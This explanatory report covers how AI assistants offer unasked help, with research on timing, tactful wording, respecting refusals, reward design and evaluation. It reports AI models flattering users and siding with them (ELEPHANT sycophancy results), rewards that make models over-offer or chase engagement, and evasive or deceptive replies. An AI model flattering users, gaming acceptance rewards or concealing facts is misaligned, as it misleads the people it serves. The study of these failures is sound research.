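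People could also choose the level of initiative themselves. Liu, Karoui and colleagues suggest three settings that people could switch between during a task: the assistant helps automatically, signals that help is available, or waits for a request. This would suit the developers who wanted opposite things, and students in Chen and colleagues' study asked for similar controls. But changing settings takes effort, and someone who never asks for help may never open the menu, so the designer still needs to choose a sensible default. None of these studies compared adjustable initiative with a good fixed setting.

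A snooze button would let the consultant stop offers for an hour without turning them off. It could also make her refusals easier to interpret. In interviews before their field study, Kuo and colleagues found that developers often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disliked the idea. A single "dismiss" button records both as the same refusal. Separate buttons for "not now" and "not useful" would show whether the assistant should change its timing or its suggestions. These studies didn't test snoozing separately, so its benefit is still a guess.

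Undo mainly makes it safer for an assistant to act without asking. In the earlier example, unwanted outlines carried a penalty of 10 for the consultant. If she could remove them with one click and the penalty fell to 5, acting would be better than offering once p passed 50 percent instead of 78. The undo has to work properly, though. One developer in Kuo and colleagues' study said suggestions "messed up the code file", so the developer had to reverse the changes and paste the useful parts in by hand.

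Undo also doesn't reduce c, since the consultant has already seen that the assistant thought she needed help. Nor can it recall an email to a client or restore the confidentiality of a file the assistant has read. Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a fixed limit that benefits can't outweigh. Without permission, an assistant may ask for access to the file but may not open it, however sure it is that the consultant needs help.

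## What a respectful offer requires of an assistant

Permission determines which files an assistant may open, but not how it should talk to their owner. Some AI companies publish standards for how their assistants should talk to people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and includes short examples of good and bad replies.

Several of its rules affect offers of help. The assistant should avoid condescending or judgmental language, over-explaining, diagnosing, and unsolicited personal remarks. In one example, someone asks for help with algebra while a television is on in the background, and a reply suggesting that they turn it off first breaks these rules. The assistant may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it must respect the user's final decision.

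The rules differ in how easily others can set them aside.

| Subject | What OpenAI asks of the assistant | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Don't patronize people or comment on them unasked | Users and developers, even implicitly |
| Honesty | Don't mislead, including by leaving out important facts | Users and developers, by explicit instruction |
| Company interests | Don't pursue revenue or upgrades as a goal | Nobody |
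| Real-world ties | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance | Nobody |

A tutoring company could therefore override the rule against personal remarks by telling its assistant to comment on students' effort. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends such flexible defaults because they let people choose the tone they want. But a user who receives patronizing offers may not know that the company behind the app chose that tone.

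The rules on tone have probably changed little, since later updates (the newest from August 2026) dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the assistant's own limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. These rules prohibit insulting offers, but they don't specify how much help the assistant should offer unasked or whether it may repeat an offer that someone has declined.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude that describes the values and behavior the company wants and explains why. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list. Reasons may guide an assistant better than rules when it has to make an awkward offer, since no list can cover every situation. But outsiders can more easily check a pop-up against a rule than against a value. Both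 companies acknowledge that their models don't always meet their standards.

### Tact and flattery

Unlike flattery, tact changes how an assistant conveys a judgment without changing the judgment. If the consultant's presentation ends weakly, a tactful assistant might say, "The ending could do more with the March figures." Saying "The ending is perfect" would be flattery. Researchers call such flattery social sycophancy when it protects a user's self-image at the expense of sound judgment or honest advice.

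In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a sycophancy test called ELEPHANT, based on Goffman's concept of face. They gave eight AI models 3,027 requests for personal advice and had GPT-4o label both the models' replies and replies written by people. The table shows how often each behavior appeared.

| Behavior | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforts without criticizing | 76% | 22% |
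| Hedges, or suggests instead of telling | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

The researchers tested for a fifth behavior, siding with someone who acted badly, using a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They chose 2,000 posts in which the top commenter said the writer was at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 42 percent of them.

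The top comment on Reddit isn't always right, and strangers on the internet may offer too little comfort. Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human replies to the advice requests as correct answers either. The models are also old now, and OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

This test has a more serious problem as a way to judge offers of help. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that such measures also penalize *receptiveness*, or showing that you have considered someone's view even though you disagree. They took comments in which people on the same forum told a poster they were in the wrong, and had an AI model reword them more receptively while keeping the verdict, which it did in 98 percent of cases. Yet the reworded comments scored clearly higher on a measure combining three of the ELEPHANT behaviors with positivity.

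The researchers then asked 200 people to compare original replies with reworded ones. People rated the reworded human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong also preferred the reworded comments, so sympathy for that person doesn't fully explain the preference.

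When the original reply came from an AI model, however, rewording it raised the rating by only 0.13 points. The models were already much more receptive than the Reddit commenters, who can be harsh. Most of the benefit may therefore come from not being rude, and a polite assistant may gain little from becoming more polite. Participants also only guessed how somebody else would react. Nobody measured whether people who learned they were in the wrong took the advice.

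### Deciding first and choosing the words afterwards

Isley and colleagues also measured whether newer models change their verdicts to please the user. Each model judged the same conflict twice, once in the writer's own words and once as a neutral account about a third person. A score of 0.5 means the model was as likely to be softer on the writer as harsher when the writer told the story. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no general tendency to side with the user. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, so its softer verdicts outnumbered its harsher ones by 12 percentage points.

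These scores aren't comparable with ELEPHANT's 42 percent, because they compare a model with itself rather than with Reddit. They also test only one kind of pressure, so a model that judges a quarrel fairly may still praise a bad business plan.

Telling Claude and Gemini to be more receptive made them less independent, raising Claude's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote down their judgment and then reworded it, the scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50, but the replies still became much more receptive. An assistant offering help should probably work in the same order, deciding what is wrong with the slides and what would help before it considers the consultant's feelings.

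An ELEPHANT-style test would probably count "Renewal data is hard to summarize. Would you like three outlines?" as sycophantic, because it comforts the user and makes a suggestion. Training an assistant to score lower on such a test might make its offers blunter without making them more honest.

A fairer check is to compare the offer with a blunt version, such as "Your slides have no clear argument. I can draft three." It is fine if the tactful version makes the consultant more willing to accept, but both versions should leave her with the same beliefs about her slides and what the help would do. The tactful version is flattery if it leaves her thinking that the slides are nearly finished.

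### From the first offer to a refusal

These results and the experiments on wording and timing suggest a sequence of steps for offering help. No experiment has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

An assistant should begin an offer of help by talking about the task rather than the person. If it tells a consultant "This chart uses last year's figures," she can check the chart, whereas "You seem to be struggling" is a judgment she may dispute. In an example from OpenAI, someone who has been drawing for a while says they are still bad at faces. In the good reply, the assistant says that faces are among the hardest things to draw and suggests practicing one feature at a time.

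The assistant should offer the smallest help that would be useful. Sierksma and Brummelman's experiments with hints suggest that this may not spare anyone's feelings, but a small piece of help takes less time to check and leaves the person more of the work that she may want to do or learn from. The help still has to be useful, though, and someone with ten minutes left may need a finished outline.

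Refusing an offer should take almost no effort. A note the user can ignore is better than a window they have to close, and the assistant shouldn't ask for a reason. Harari and Amir's results suggest that this may not protect the user's pride, but it does protect their time and control over their work.

If a user declines help, the assistant should accept that without comment. Replying "No problem, though most people find this step tricky" is a second attempt to persuade the user and implies that they chose badly. They may have a good reason that the assistant can't detect. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant makes a similar mistake by asking whether it can help with anything else after the user says goodbye.

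If a user declines help, the assistant should leave it where she can find it, because she may only have been busy. If she comes back for it an hour later, she is asking for help, which is less threatening than being offered it unprompted. Reminding her every ten minutes would remove this advantage.

The assistant should never overstate the user's ability. In the drawing example, the bad reply is "I bet you're better than you think", because the assistant hasn't seen any of the drawings. False praise also undermines the offer, because someone who is told that her outline is excellent has less reason to accept help with it. If she later presents the outline to a client, she bears the consequences of its flaws.

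### A student, a patient and an employee

In three invented exchanges, the same sequence leads to quite different behavior.

A student tells an AI tutor that a rectangle of 6 by 8 meters has an area of 14. The tutor writes, "14 is what you get by adding the two sides. Do you want to see the rectangle divided into squares?" The message comments on her answer rather than on her, and the drawing leaves her to find the solution. She types "no im fine," and the tutor replies "Okay" and leaves a button for the drawing beside the exercise. Two questions later, she adds the sides of a 5 by 7 rectangle, then presses the button and counts 35 squares. The tutor tells her that 35 is right without praising her talent.

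If the student never pressed the button, the tutor could still offer help later in the year, because she had refused only one drawing. If she made several more mistakes of the same kind, it could offer something different, such as a worked example, or suggest that she show the problem to her teacher.

A patient tells a clinic's assistant that he has been skipping his blood pressure tablets because they make him dizzy. It replies, "These tablets can cause dizziness, and there may be another one that suits you better. I can write two questions for you to take to your pharmacist." He answers that he doesn't want to bother anyone. The assistant writes, "All right. You can ask me for the questions later. Stopping some of these tablets suddenly can be dangerous, so please check before you skip any more."

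The last sentence gives him a fact he needs to make his decision, though it may look like a comment on his refusal. He can turn down help with writing the questions and still have a right to know the risk. The assistant also doesn't tell him he is managing his condition well, because he isn't.

A consultant is checking her slides where two colleagues can see her screen. They could also read a message about a mistake, so the assistant only puts a small dot beside a chart. She ignores it until her colleagues have gone, then clicks on it and reads, "This chart uses last year's figures. Update it?" She accepts, and the assistant marks what it changed.

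Software can detect that she is sharing her screen in a video call, but not that somebody is standing behind her, so the discreet version seems the better default at work. But a dot is easy to miss. If she is about to send the chart to the client, the assistant should tell her, even at the risk of embarrassing her.

### How far an assistant may press

Accepting a refusal without comment works badly when the person refused because of a mistaken belief. Suppose the consultant writes, "No thanks, you can't read spreadsheets," to an assistant that can. The assistant can correct her in one sentence and then drop the subject. Koko took a similar approach in its replies to people who were reluctant to contact a crisis line.

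Anything beyond such a correction needs more care. OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or emphasizing only one side. Using guilt or invented deadlines would clearly break this rule. A true statement can break it too, if the assistant chose it only because it would change her mind. The assistant can check by asking whether it would also have mentioned a fact that counted against accepting, such as that its outlines often get renewal rates wrong.

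### Who benefits from higher uptake

A company that wants people to accept more help may simply want them to use its product more. Tactful offers would then be a gentler form of advertising. Even an honest message could be advertising if the assistant sends it because usage is falling and not because anyone needs help.

OpenAI says it intends to optimize its models' replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time users spend without benefit. It seems to have acted on this in March 2026, when it announced an update to reduce teasing phrases in ChatGPT's replies, such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The update also shows that an offer at the end of a reply can easily become a way to lure users into continuing.

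The sequence gives some protection, since small pieces of help should often shorten a session and the assistant doesn't pursue people who decline. But it governs only what the assistant does. OpenAI points out that its Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so a product team could still schedule three polite pop-ups an hour. The company also decides which time counts as beneficial, and users can't check that decision without data on whether the help they accepted benefited them.

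### Whether tact hides the truth

Disguising help to spare someone's feelings can be dishonest. If an assistant quietly repaired the consultant's formula and let her believe she had got it right, it would deceive her about her own work. OpenAI treats withholding information as a kind of lying when that information would materially change what the user believes. The sequence avoids this because the consultant always knows that she is getting help and what it is for, and the assistant leaves out only its opinion of her.

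That reply is weaker when the offer leaves out something she would want to know. Suppose the offer appeared because the software detected that she had deleted the same paragraph four times. A message about the difficulty of renewal data would be true, but it wouldn't disclose that the software was tracking her edits. A link explaining why she received the offer would disclose the tracking without mentioning her deletions in the offer itself.

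Repeated tact can also mislead. After twenty considerate offers about twenty charts, the consultant may still not realize that charts are her weak point. If she asks, the assistant should answer plainly. If she doesn't, OpenAI's standards conflict, because under them the assistant should be forthright but should also not comment on people unasked. A reasonable compromise would be to offer to review her recent charts.

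Companies can also override the honesty rule with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI marks the evasive answer as correct, but warns that misleading people this way may violate its usage policies. The maker of a writing app could perhaps give a similar instruction to hide how much of a text the assistant wrote.

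### When a refusal is dangerous

The sequence assumes that the person can safely say no. Someone who has just taken an overdose can't, and an assistant that answered her refusal with "Okay" would abandon her. In an emergency, the assistant should repeat the offer, explain plainly why, and ask direct questions. It should still tell her the truth about what will happen if she calls for help, including whether the police might come, which was a common worry among Koko's users.

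OpenAI's 2025 rule on imminent harm, which *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes and tests, asks the assistant to try to prevent the harm without waiting for a request. But it also forbids overstepping, judging or prescribing a solution, and asks for a disclaimer and generic advice. When Ahmed and colleagues used AI models to check replies against this rule, the models marked some as violations because they explained how to perform CPR. Wording that protects people from a bossy assistant in ordinary situations could therefore also keep an assistant from giving lifesaving instructions in an emergency.

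Even a well-worded exception for emergencies would cover only what the assistant writes to the user. OpenAI requires the assistant to always stay within the actions the user has agreed to, even when going further seems to be in her interest. Read literally, this rule would stop an assistant with access to a user's email from writing to her sister after the user stopped replying. The rule prevents false alarms and messages sent without people's knowledge, which could make them say less next time. In a real emergency, though, someone could die because the assistant didn't act. People could agree in advance on whom the assistant may contact and when, but those who most need such an arrangement may be the least likely to make it.

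Slow harm is even harder to handle. A patient who skips his tablets may never be in imminent danger, and a student who refuses every hint won't fail until June. An exception broad enough to include them would let the assistant override almost any refusal. The assistant can tell them what they risk and ask whether it may involve the pharmacist or the teacher. If they say no, it has to accept that too, even though some of them will be worse off.

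## Training assistants to offer help well

Developers have to train an assistant to offer help well, because written guidance alone doesn't ensure that it will. Training is easier if they divide the behavior into decisions they can score separately. In the table, the consultant is working on a chart that uses last year's figures.

| Decision | In the consultant's case | What could teach it |
|---|---|---|
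| Detect a need | Notice the old figures | Records of work, marked with the moments when help was useful |
| Decide whether to speak | Wait until she finishes the slide | A reward that subtracts something for every interruption |
| Choose how much to offer | Point out the figures, or replace them | How well she does afterwards |
| Word the offer | Mention the chart, not her | Pairs of good and bad messages about the same problem |
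| Respond to a refusal | Drop the subject but keep the offer within reach | Conversations that continue after a refusal |

Many training methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses, a rule called the reward scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Since real people can't react to millions of practice messages, researchers often use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person.

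### Why acceptance is a poor reward

The easiest reward to collect is a user's click on "yes" when the assistant offers help. The table compares three policies for when to offer help, over a period with 50 moments when help would be useful. The numbers are illustrative.

| Policy | Offers | Accepted | Useful | Acceptance rate | Useful minus all other offers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 30 | 60% | −40 | 0.40 |
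| B | 40 | 30 | 27 | 75% | +14 | 0.60 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | +5 | 0.18 |

Rewarding each accepted offer favors A over B by 60 to 30, although half of the help that people accept from A turns out to be useless. Rewarding only useful offers still slightly favors A, because its 70 wasted offers carry no penalty. If a useful offer earns 1 point and every other offer loses 1, A scores −40 and B scores +14. B scores higher whenever the penalty for a wasted offer is more than about a twentieth of the reward for a useful one.

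C ranks first by acceptance rate, but it misses 45 of the 50 moments of need. F1, a standard measure, penalizes both wasted offers and missed moments. It is twice the number of useful offers, divided by the sum of all offers and all moments of need.

*SHUSH* (Liang, Homsi and Datta, 2026) found A's problem in the reward for MMDuet2, an assistant that comments on video as it plays. On one test set, MMDuet2 made 6,961 comments when only 1,723 moments called for one. Its reward measured how good the latest comment was during each event but didn't count the comments. The penalty for speaking at the wrong time was divided by the number of quiet moments, so a badly timed comment lost fewer points in a video with more of them. In a video with one event and 100 quiet moments, a badly timed comment would lose 0.005 points and a perfect one could earn about 2.6. By the same reasoning as in the threshold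 for offers, this reward favors speaking whenever the model has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being right.

Liang and colleagues replaced this with a reward based on F1. The retrained model made 60 percent fewer comments, and its F1 for timing rose from 0.26 to 0.40. On another set of videos, where MMDuet2 had commented very little, the retrained model commented more, so it hadn't just learned to comment less. A stricter version cut comments by 82.5 percent but caught only 30 percent of the important moments, compared with MMDuet2's 65 percent. Developers therefore still have to decide how many missed moments they would accept to avoid an interruption.

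Learning from refusals can lead an assistant to offer help too rarely. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, an assistant that gets 1 point when a user engages with its help and 0 when the user rejects it. If Coco learned only from these reactions, it could make fewer and fewer offers and so receive less feedback to correct itself. It therefore also uses what people do on the computer afterwards to look for missed chances to help, though these are only guesses about what the person would have wanted.

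### A small model for deciding when to speak

Constantly checking whether to speak can take a lot of computation. One demonstration program runs a language model every 15 seconds to decide. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller model for this decision in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* The smaller model links each event, such as editing a file or opening a web page, to the files and pages involved, then estimates the probability that the latest event calls for help. It also ranks the files and pages that matter most. A language model writes a suggestion only if the probability is at least 50 percent.

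The small model took 11 milliseconds per check on a server, while two language models took 40 and 79. It was also better at choosing when to offer a suggestion. Given one event that called for a suggestion and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 74 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best language model. Its lead was smaller, and its own score lower, at recognizing events after which any suggestion would be unwelcome. There it scored 64 percent and the best language model 60, when guessing would give 50.

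These language models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a small trigger beats today's best models. Timing also contributed less than the paper's title suggests. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed the trigger, the F1 score for suggestions fell by 3.2 points out of 100. When they kept the trigger but replaced the relevant files and pages with random ones, the score fell by 8.6 points. The topic of a suggestion seems to matter more than its timing, at least to the AI judge that scored the suggestions, but that judge wasn't doing any work that a suggestion could interrupt.

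Some of the training labels also came from accepted suggestions, so the trigger may have the same weakness as counting clicks. The trigger is small enough to run on a laptop, so the assistant can monitor files and searches without sending every event to a company's server. But when the trigger fires, the recent history still goes to the language model, which may run elsewhere.

### Rewarding easy questions

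Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a method called PPP, short for productivity, proactivity and personalization, in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. Proactivity here means asking questions about a task the user has already handed over, which is related to offering help but probably less threatening.

The researchers took precise programming and research tasks and had a language model make the instructions vague. A simulated user knew the precise version and had one of 20 preferences, such as wanting no questions or wanting them only at the beginning. The agent's reward was the sum of three parts:

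- **Productivity:** points for a correct result.
- **Proactivity:** +0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer, −0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer, and −0.5 for each one that required extra work from the user.
- **Personalization:** +0.05 for following the user's preference, and a penalty for each violation.

The table shows scores out of 100 for finding the parts of a program that need changing.

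| Training | Correct result | Low effort for the user | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPP | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Reward for results only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Rewarding only results made the agent much better at the task but worse at respecting preferences. Adding the other two rewards fixed this with almost no loss in results. An assistant that offers help could have a similar reward that accounts for the interruption and the harm to the person's self-view instead of the effort of answering.

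In 300 sessions with 33 people who could program, the PPP agent had an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the model before training and 3.79 for OpenAI's GPT-5. PPP was rated almost as highly as GPT-5 even though it solved fewer of the problems (71 percent against 85), so people seem to have valued its questions. They said the number of questions was about right in 79 percent of PPP's sessions, but some complained that it asked too many questions, asked questions that were too general, or went in circles when they didn't have the details. High-effort questions had stayed very rare in training, but PPP asked real people more of them than the other models did, so the simulated user was apparently a poor guide to what people find tiring.

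### Learning from experts' conversations

Conversations between experts and the people they help can replace the simulated user. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, used 2,000 conversations between pharmacists and patients. Their method, Learn-to-Ask, stops a conversation at each turn and uses a language model to extract what the pharmacist learned in the rest of it. The model being trained then asks its own question, which earns 1 point if it targets one of those facts, half a point if it is relevant but imprecise, and nothing otherwise. These points count only if the model also correctly judges whether the conversation should continue.

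Training a model to learn what experts are trying to find out seems to work better than training it to imitate their words. In the smaller of two models, this training raised the share of precisely targeted questions from 13 to 41 percent, and the share of conversations it ended at the right point from 16 to 93 percent. A model trained to copy the pharmacists' next message scored 8 and 74 percent on the same two measures.

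The same approach could teach an assistant when to speak, using records of good tutors or helpful colleagues. But these records show only what the expert did, not whether silence would have been better, and a model trained on them also copies the expert's bad habits. The pharmacists tended to finish within three to five turns, and Wei and colleagues note that an expert may leave out a critical safety question, such as one about allergies. Their method also tries to exclude very general facts from the targets, because the model could earn points by asking about them in every conversation. These facts include whether the patient is pregnant, which is the most important question for some medicines.

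Alibaba put a version into an online service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in past data from a service staffed by people. This doesn't show that patients got better advice, and the two services may have had different customers. A purchase is also a kind of accepted offer, so it has the same weakness when used as a reward.

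### Leaving the decisions to the person

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to do the predictable part of the work and stop where the programmer has a real choice. They base this on empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's next action can influence what happens later. Typing an obvious line gives a programmer little influence, so the assistant can do it without taking a decision away from her.

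The method, called Empower, needs no clicks or ratings. A language model reads part of a finished program and estimates how likely the text that follows is. The assistant learns to suggest the largest number of words or symbols i for which

−log₂ P(next i words or symbols) < η

where η is a threshold the researchers choose. An η of 0.32 corresponds to a probability of 0.8. Suppose the next four symbols have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.81, and the fourth lowers it to 0.24, so the assistant learns to suggest three and stop.

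Eighteen people tried both this assistant, set to a looser threshold, and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight percent said they would enjoy using the trained one more. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2 percent of the untrained one's, a relative increase of 31 percent but a difference of less than two percentage points.

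The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. Most people preferred it, but by these figures they accepted roughly 17 suggestions each from it and 21 from the other assistant. A reward for every accepted suggestion would therefore have favored the less popular assistant. People also deleted less of the text they had accepted from the trained assistant.

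The trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long, so people may have preferred them because there was less to read. The programs used for training were also written by another AI model. A more basic problem is that Empower stops where the next step is hard to predict, which may be where someone is stuck. It would label the axes of the consultant's chart and leave the argument to her. This suits her if she knows what she wants to say, but she may need the most help when she is still working that out.

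Tutors need a different way to choose how much help to give, because a student may benefit from doing the predictable part herself. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards an AI tutor for how much a simulated student improves between tests taken before and after the session. A complete answer earns no reward if the student learns nothing from it, even if she would have gladly accepted it. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that gives more support when a learner stalls and reduces it once the learner uses it.

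### Teaching an assistant how to word an offer

Developers can start with written principles. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave three models a range of personalities, each based on about ten first-person statements. A statement for offers of help might be "When I notice a mistake, I describe the mistake, not the person who made it."

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) introduced principles much earlier, during pretraining, when a model first learns language. They added short first-person comments, based on a written constitution, to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. The model later followed the constitution better than one that saw the comments only near the end of pretraining. But the constitution was about moral values, and a company may not need to retrain a model from the beginning to make its pop-ups more tactful.

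Contrasting examples can show differences that are hard to describe in a principle. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) lists pairs of opposite instructions. In one pair, the first instruction tells a model to assert its superiority and feel free to be condescending, and the second tells it to use a humble tone and treat the user as an equal. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used instructions like these to have models answer the same questions once rudely and once respectfully, and collected 400 matched pairs of answers for each model. Their training method, PACE, finds how the model's internal activity differs between the two kinds of answer and shifts it toward the respectful kind. The aim is a model that is hard to make rude even on request.

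The matching is useful because just suppressing examples of rudeness can fail. One older method made a model less likely to reproduce specific rude answers, but raised its score for avoiding rudeness only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. Two others scored above 70 for avoiding rudeness, but produced replies so incoherent that they scored about 1 out of 100 for quality. Li and colleagues report that PACE reduced the unwanted behavior and kept replies coherent, but moderately weakened the models' general abilities.

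An offer of help can hurt someone without being rude. "You seem to be stuck. Would you like three outlines?" is polite, so training against rudeness probably wouldn't discourage it. To teach tact, developers would need pairs of messages that offer the same help for the same problem and differ only in what they imply about the person. The preferred message should also leave the person with an equally accurate view of their work, or the model will learn to flatter.

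Developers may do better to train assistants to be specific than to end messages with "Would you like me to proceed?" Harari and Amir found no sign that this question reduced self-threat. In a study of 20 people for *ProAgent* (2025), participants preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, to being asked whether they needed help.

### Can a simulated user be embarrassed?

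Simulated users could judge thousands of such pairs cheaply, but they may not react like people whose pride is at stake. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users are wordier, more consistently polite and more informative than real ones, which creates an "easy mode" for the agents they test. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students said the students lacked emotional responsiveness. An assistant trained with such users will seldom meet anyone who takes offense and quietly stops using it.

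Telling a language model to play a proud consultant may not be enough to make it act like one. It might say it feels insulted, whereas a real consultant might write "I'm fine" and close the window. *COGENT* (2026) argues that a model simulates frustration only if an experience changes the simulated person's state, and that state then changes how long they persist or what they do next. By the same reasoning, a tactless offer would have to make the simulated consultant less willing to accept the next offer or to ask for help an hour later, and developers would still have to choose the size of that effect.

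Developers could check the simulator against results from people, such as Harari and Amir's. A simulator that shows a large benefit from asking permission probably reflects a common belief about politeness. Developers should also test the simulator on unpublished results, because it may match the published ones only because the paper was in its training data.

Comparing wordings adds another problem. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that experiments on simulated users can be confounded, meaning something besides the treatment changes too. For example, if the offer mentions comparing outlines "with yours," the language model may start playing a consultant who already has a good outline. Having that outline would make her more confident, so the wording would seem more tactful than it is.

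People who fear stigma are even harder to simulate. *Who's Asking?* (2025) points out that simulating people from demographic or personality data risks stereotyping them, while reconstructing individuals from their real data raises privacy concerns. Someone hiding panic attacks, for example, would be especially unwilling to let a company use the conversations that would best teach an assistant how to talk to them.

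### Training on dignity directly

No published method seems to use people's own reports of self-threat as a reward. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, come closest to training on dignity. They score replies in emotional conversations with the formula

U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

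where each term is a rating by a small AI model. Their main system writes five possible replies and chooses the one with the highest U. They also trained a model to prefer replies with a higher U. The 2,000 artificial conversations in their dataset include people who keep asking for reassurance and people who have set boundaries that the assistant should remember. Remembering a boundary is also the closest any of these methods comes to teaching an assistant what to do after a refusal.

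The system that chose among five replies raised the average U from 0.16 to 0.41. About four fifths of the gain came from less coercion, while the rating for autonomy hardly changed (from 3.79 to 3.81). Some improvement was almost guaranteed because the same AI models chose and graded the replies. One person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's reply in 14 of them, a result that could easily be due to chance.

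*PEARL* (2026) includes emotional support in the reward for an AI tutor, but a language model again gives the score. The model can detect kind words but not whether the student felt less capable after reading them.

A company could instead ask a sample of real users how competent they feel after an offer and train a model to predict their answers. The reward would then have to subtract any predicted harm to that feeling from the benefit of the help, as the threshold for offers does with c. If the reward counted only the harm, an assistant that never offers help would get a perfect score, and one that flatters users would also score well.

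The signal may also be weak. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that personalizing a chatbot made no clear difference to people's general self-efficacy by their fifth session. Asking about the specific task right after an offer would probably detect smaller changes. But asking the consultant whether a pop-up made her feel incompetent could suggest to her that she should feel that way.

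## Measuring whether offers of help work

After training an assistant, developers have to find out whether its offers of help are useful. Automated tests are the easiest way to start because they use recordings or invented requests and don't interrupt anyone.

### Testing timing on recorded work

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell when a person is about to want help. Volunteers, mostly university students, let software take a screenshot every second for more than 500 hours in total. The software divided the recordings into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI chatbot. For each moment tested, a model received the previous five minutes of events and had to decide whether to offer help. The correct answer was "yes" if the person turned to a chatbot at that moment. The researchers chose "no" moments that resembled the "yes" moments,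 so a model couldn't do well just by staying silent while the computer was idle.

Among models without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate, at 64 percent. Its scores imply that half of the test moments were "yes" moments. The table converts these scores into counts for 1,000 moments and compares them with the counts for an assistant that always offers help.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Always offers help |
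|---|---|---|
| Needed offers | 406 | 500 |
| Unneeded offers | 261 | 500 |
| Missed needs | 94 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 239 | 0 |
| Precision | 61% | 50% |
| Recall | 81% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Precision is the share of offers that people needed, and recall is the share of needs that led to an offer. F1 combines the two in one score. An assistant that constantly offers help scores 0.67, so an F1 of 0.70 is only slightly better.

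Training on real recordings helped more than training on invented ones. With 741 real examples, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 57 to 74 percent, compared with 62 percent after training on the same number of AI-generated examples. The test didn't include today's best models, which may do better.

Precision also depends on how often people need help. If only a quarter of moments called for an offer, as in the recordings, and DeepSeek made mistakes at the same rates, its precision would fall to about 34 percent. The real figure might be higher, since the "no" moments in the test were deliberately difficult. Developers who report precision should also report how often people needed help.

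A bigger problem is that the test counts people as needing help only if they open a chatbot. A well-timed offer to someone who struggles for an hour without opening one therefore counts as a mistake. An assistant trained to do well on this test would learn to serve people who already ask for help.

### Judging the wording automatically

Other tests examine what an assistant writes. For SpecEval, Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each rule in a company's published standards, and kept 20 prompts per rule. A language model then judged whether each reply followed the rule. When the judge came from the same company as the model being judged, Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's followed OpenAI's 76 percent of the time, and Google's followed Google's 64 percent of the time.

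OpenAI's rule against condescension was one of those tested. In its example, a user writes that Massachusetts is their favorite state. The good reply asks whether the user has a favorite place there. The bad reply praises the state but adds that it is, more precisely, a commonwealth. This correction is true and polite, so a judge has to recognize that it is also condescending.

A score for a single rule is very rough. With 20 prompts, a model that follows a rule 80 percent of the time could easily score from 65 to 95 percent. It's also hard to check the judges against people, because people disagree. Ahmed and colleagues asked three people to label 60 replies and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.23 for one pair of raters and roughly 0 for the other two. Kappa is often low when nearly all replies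 follow the rules, because chance agreement is already high. Two people who each approve 90 percent of replies at random will agree 82 percent of the time. But patronizing language seems hard to judge in any case. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026) note in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* that even human judges often find it difficult to detect.

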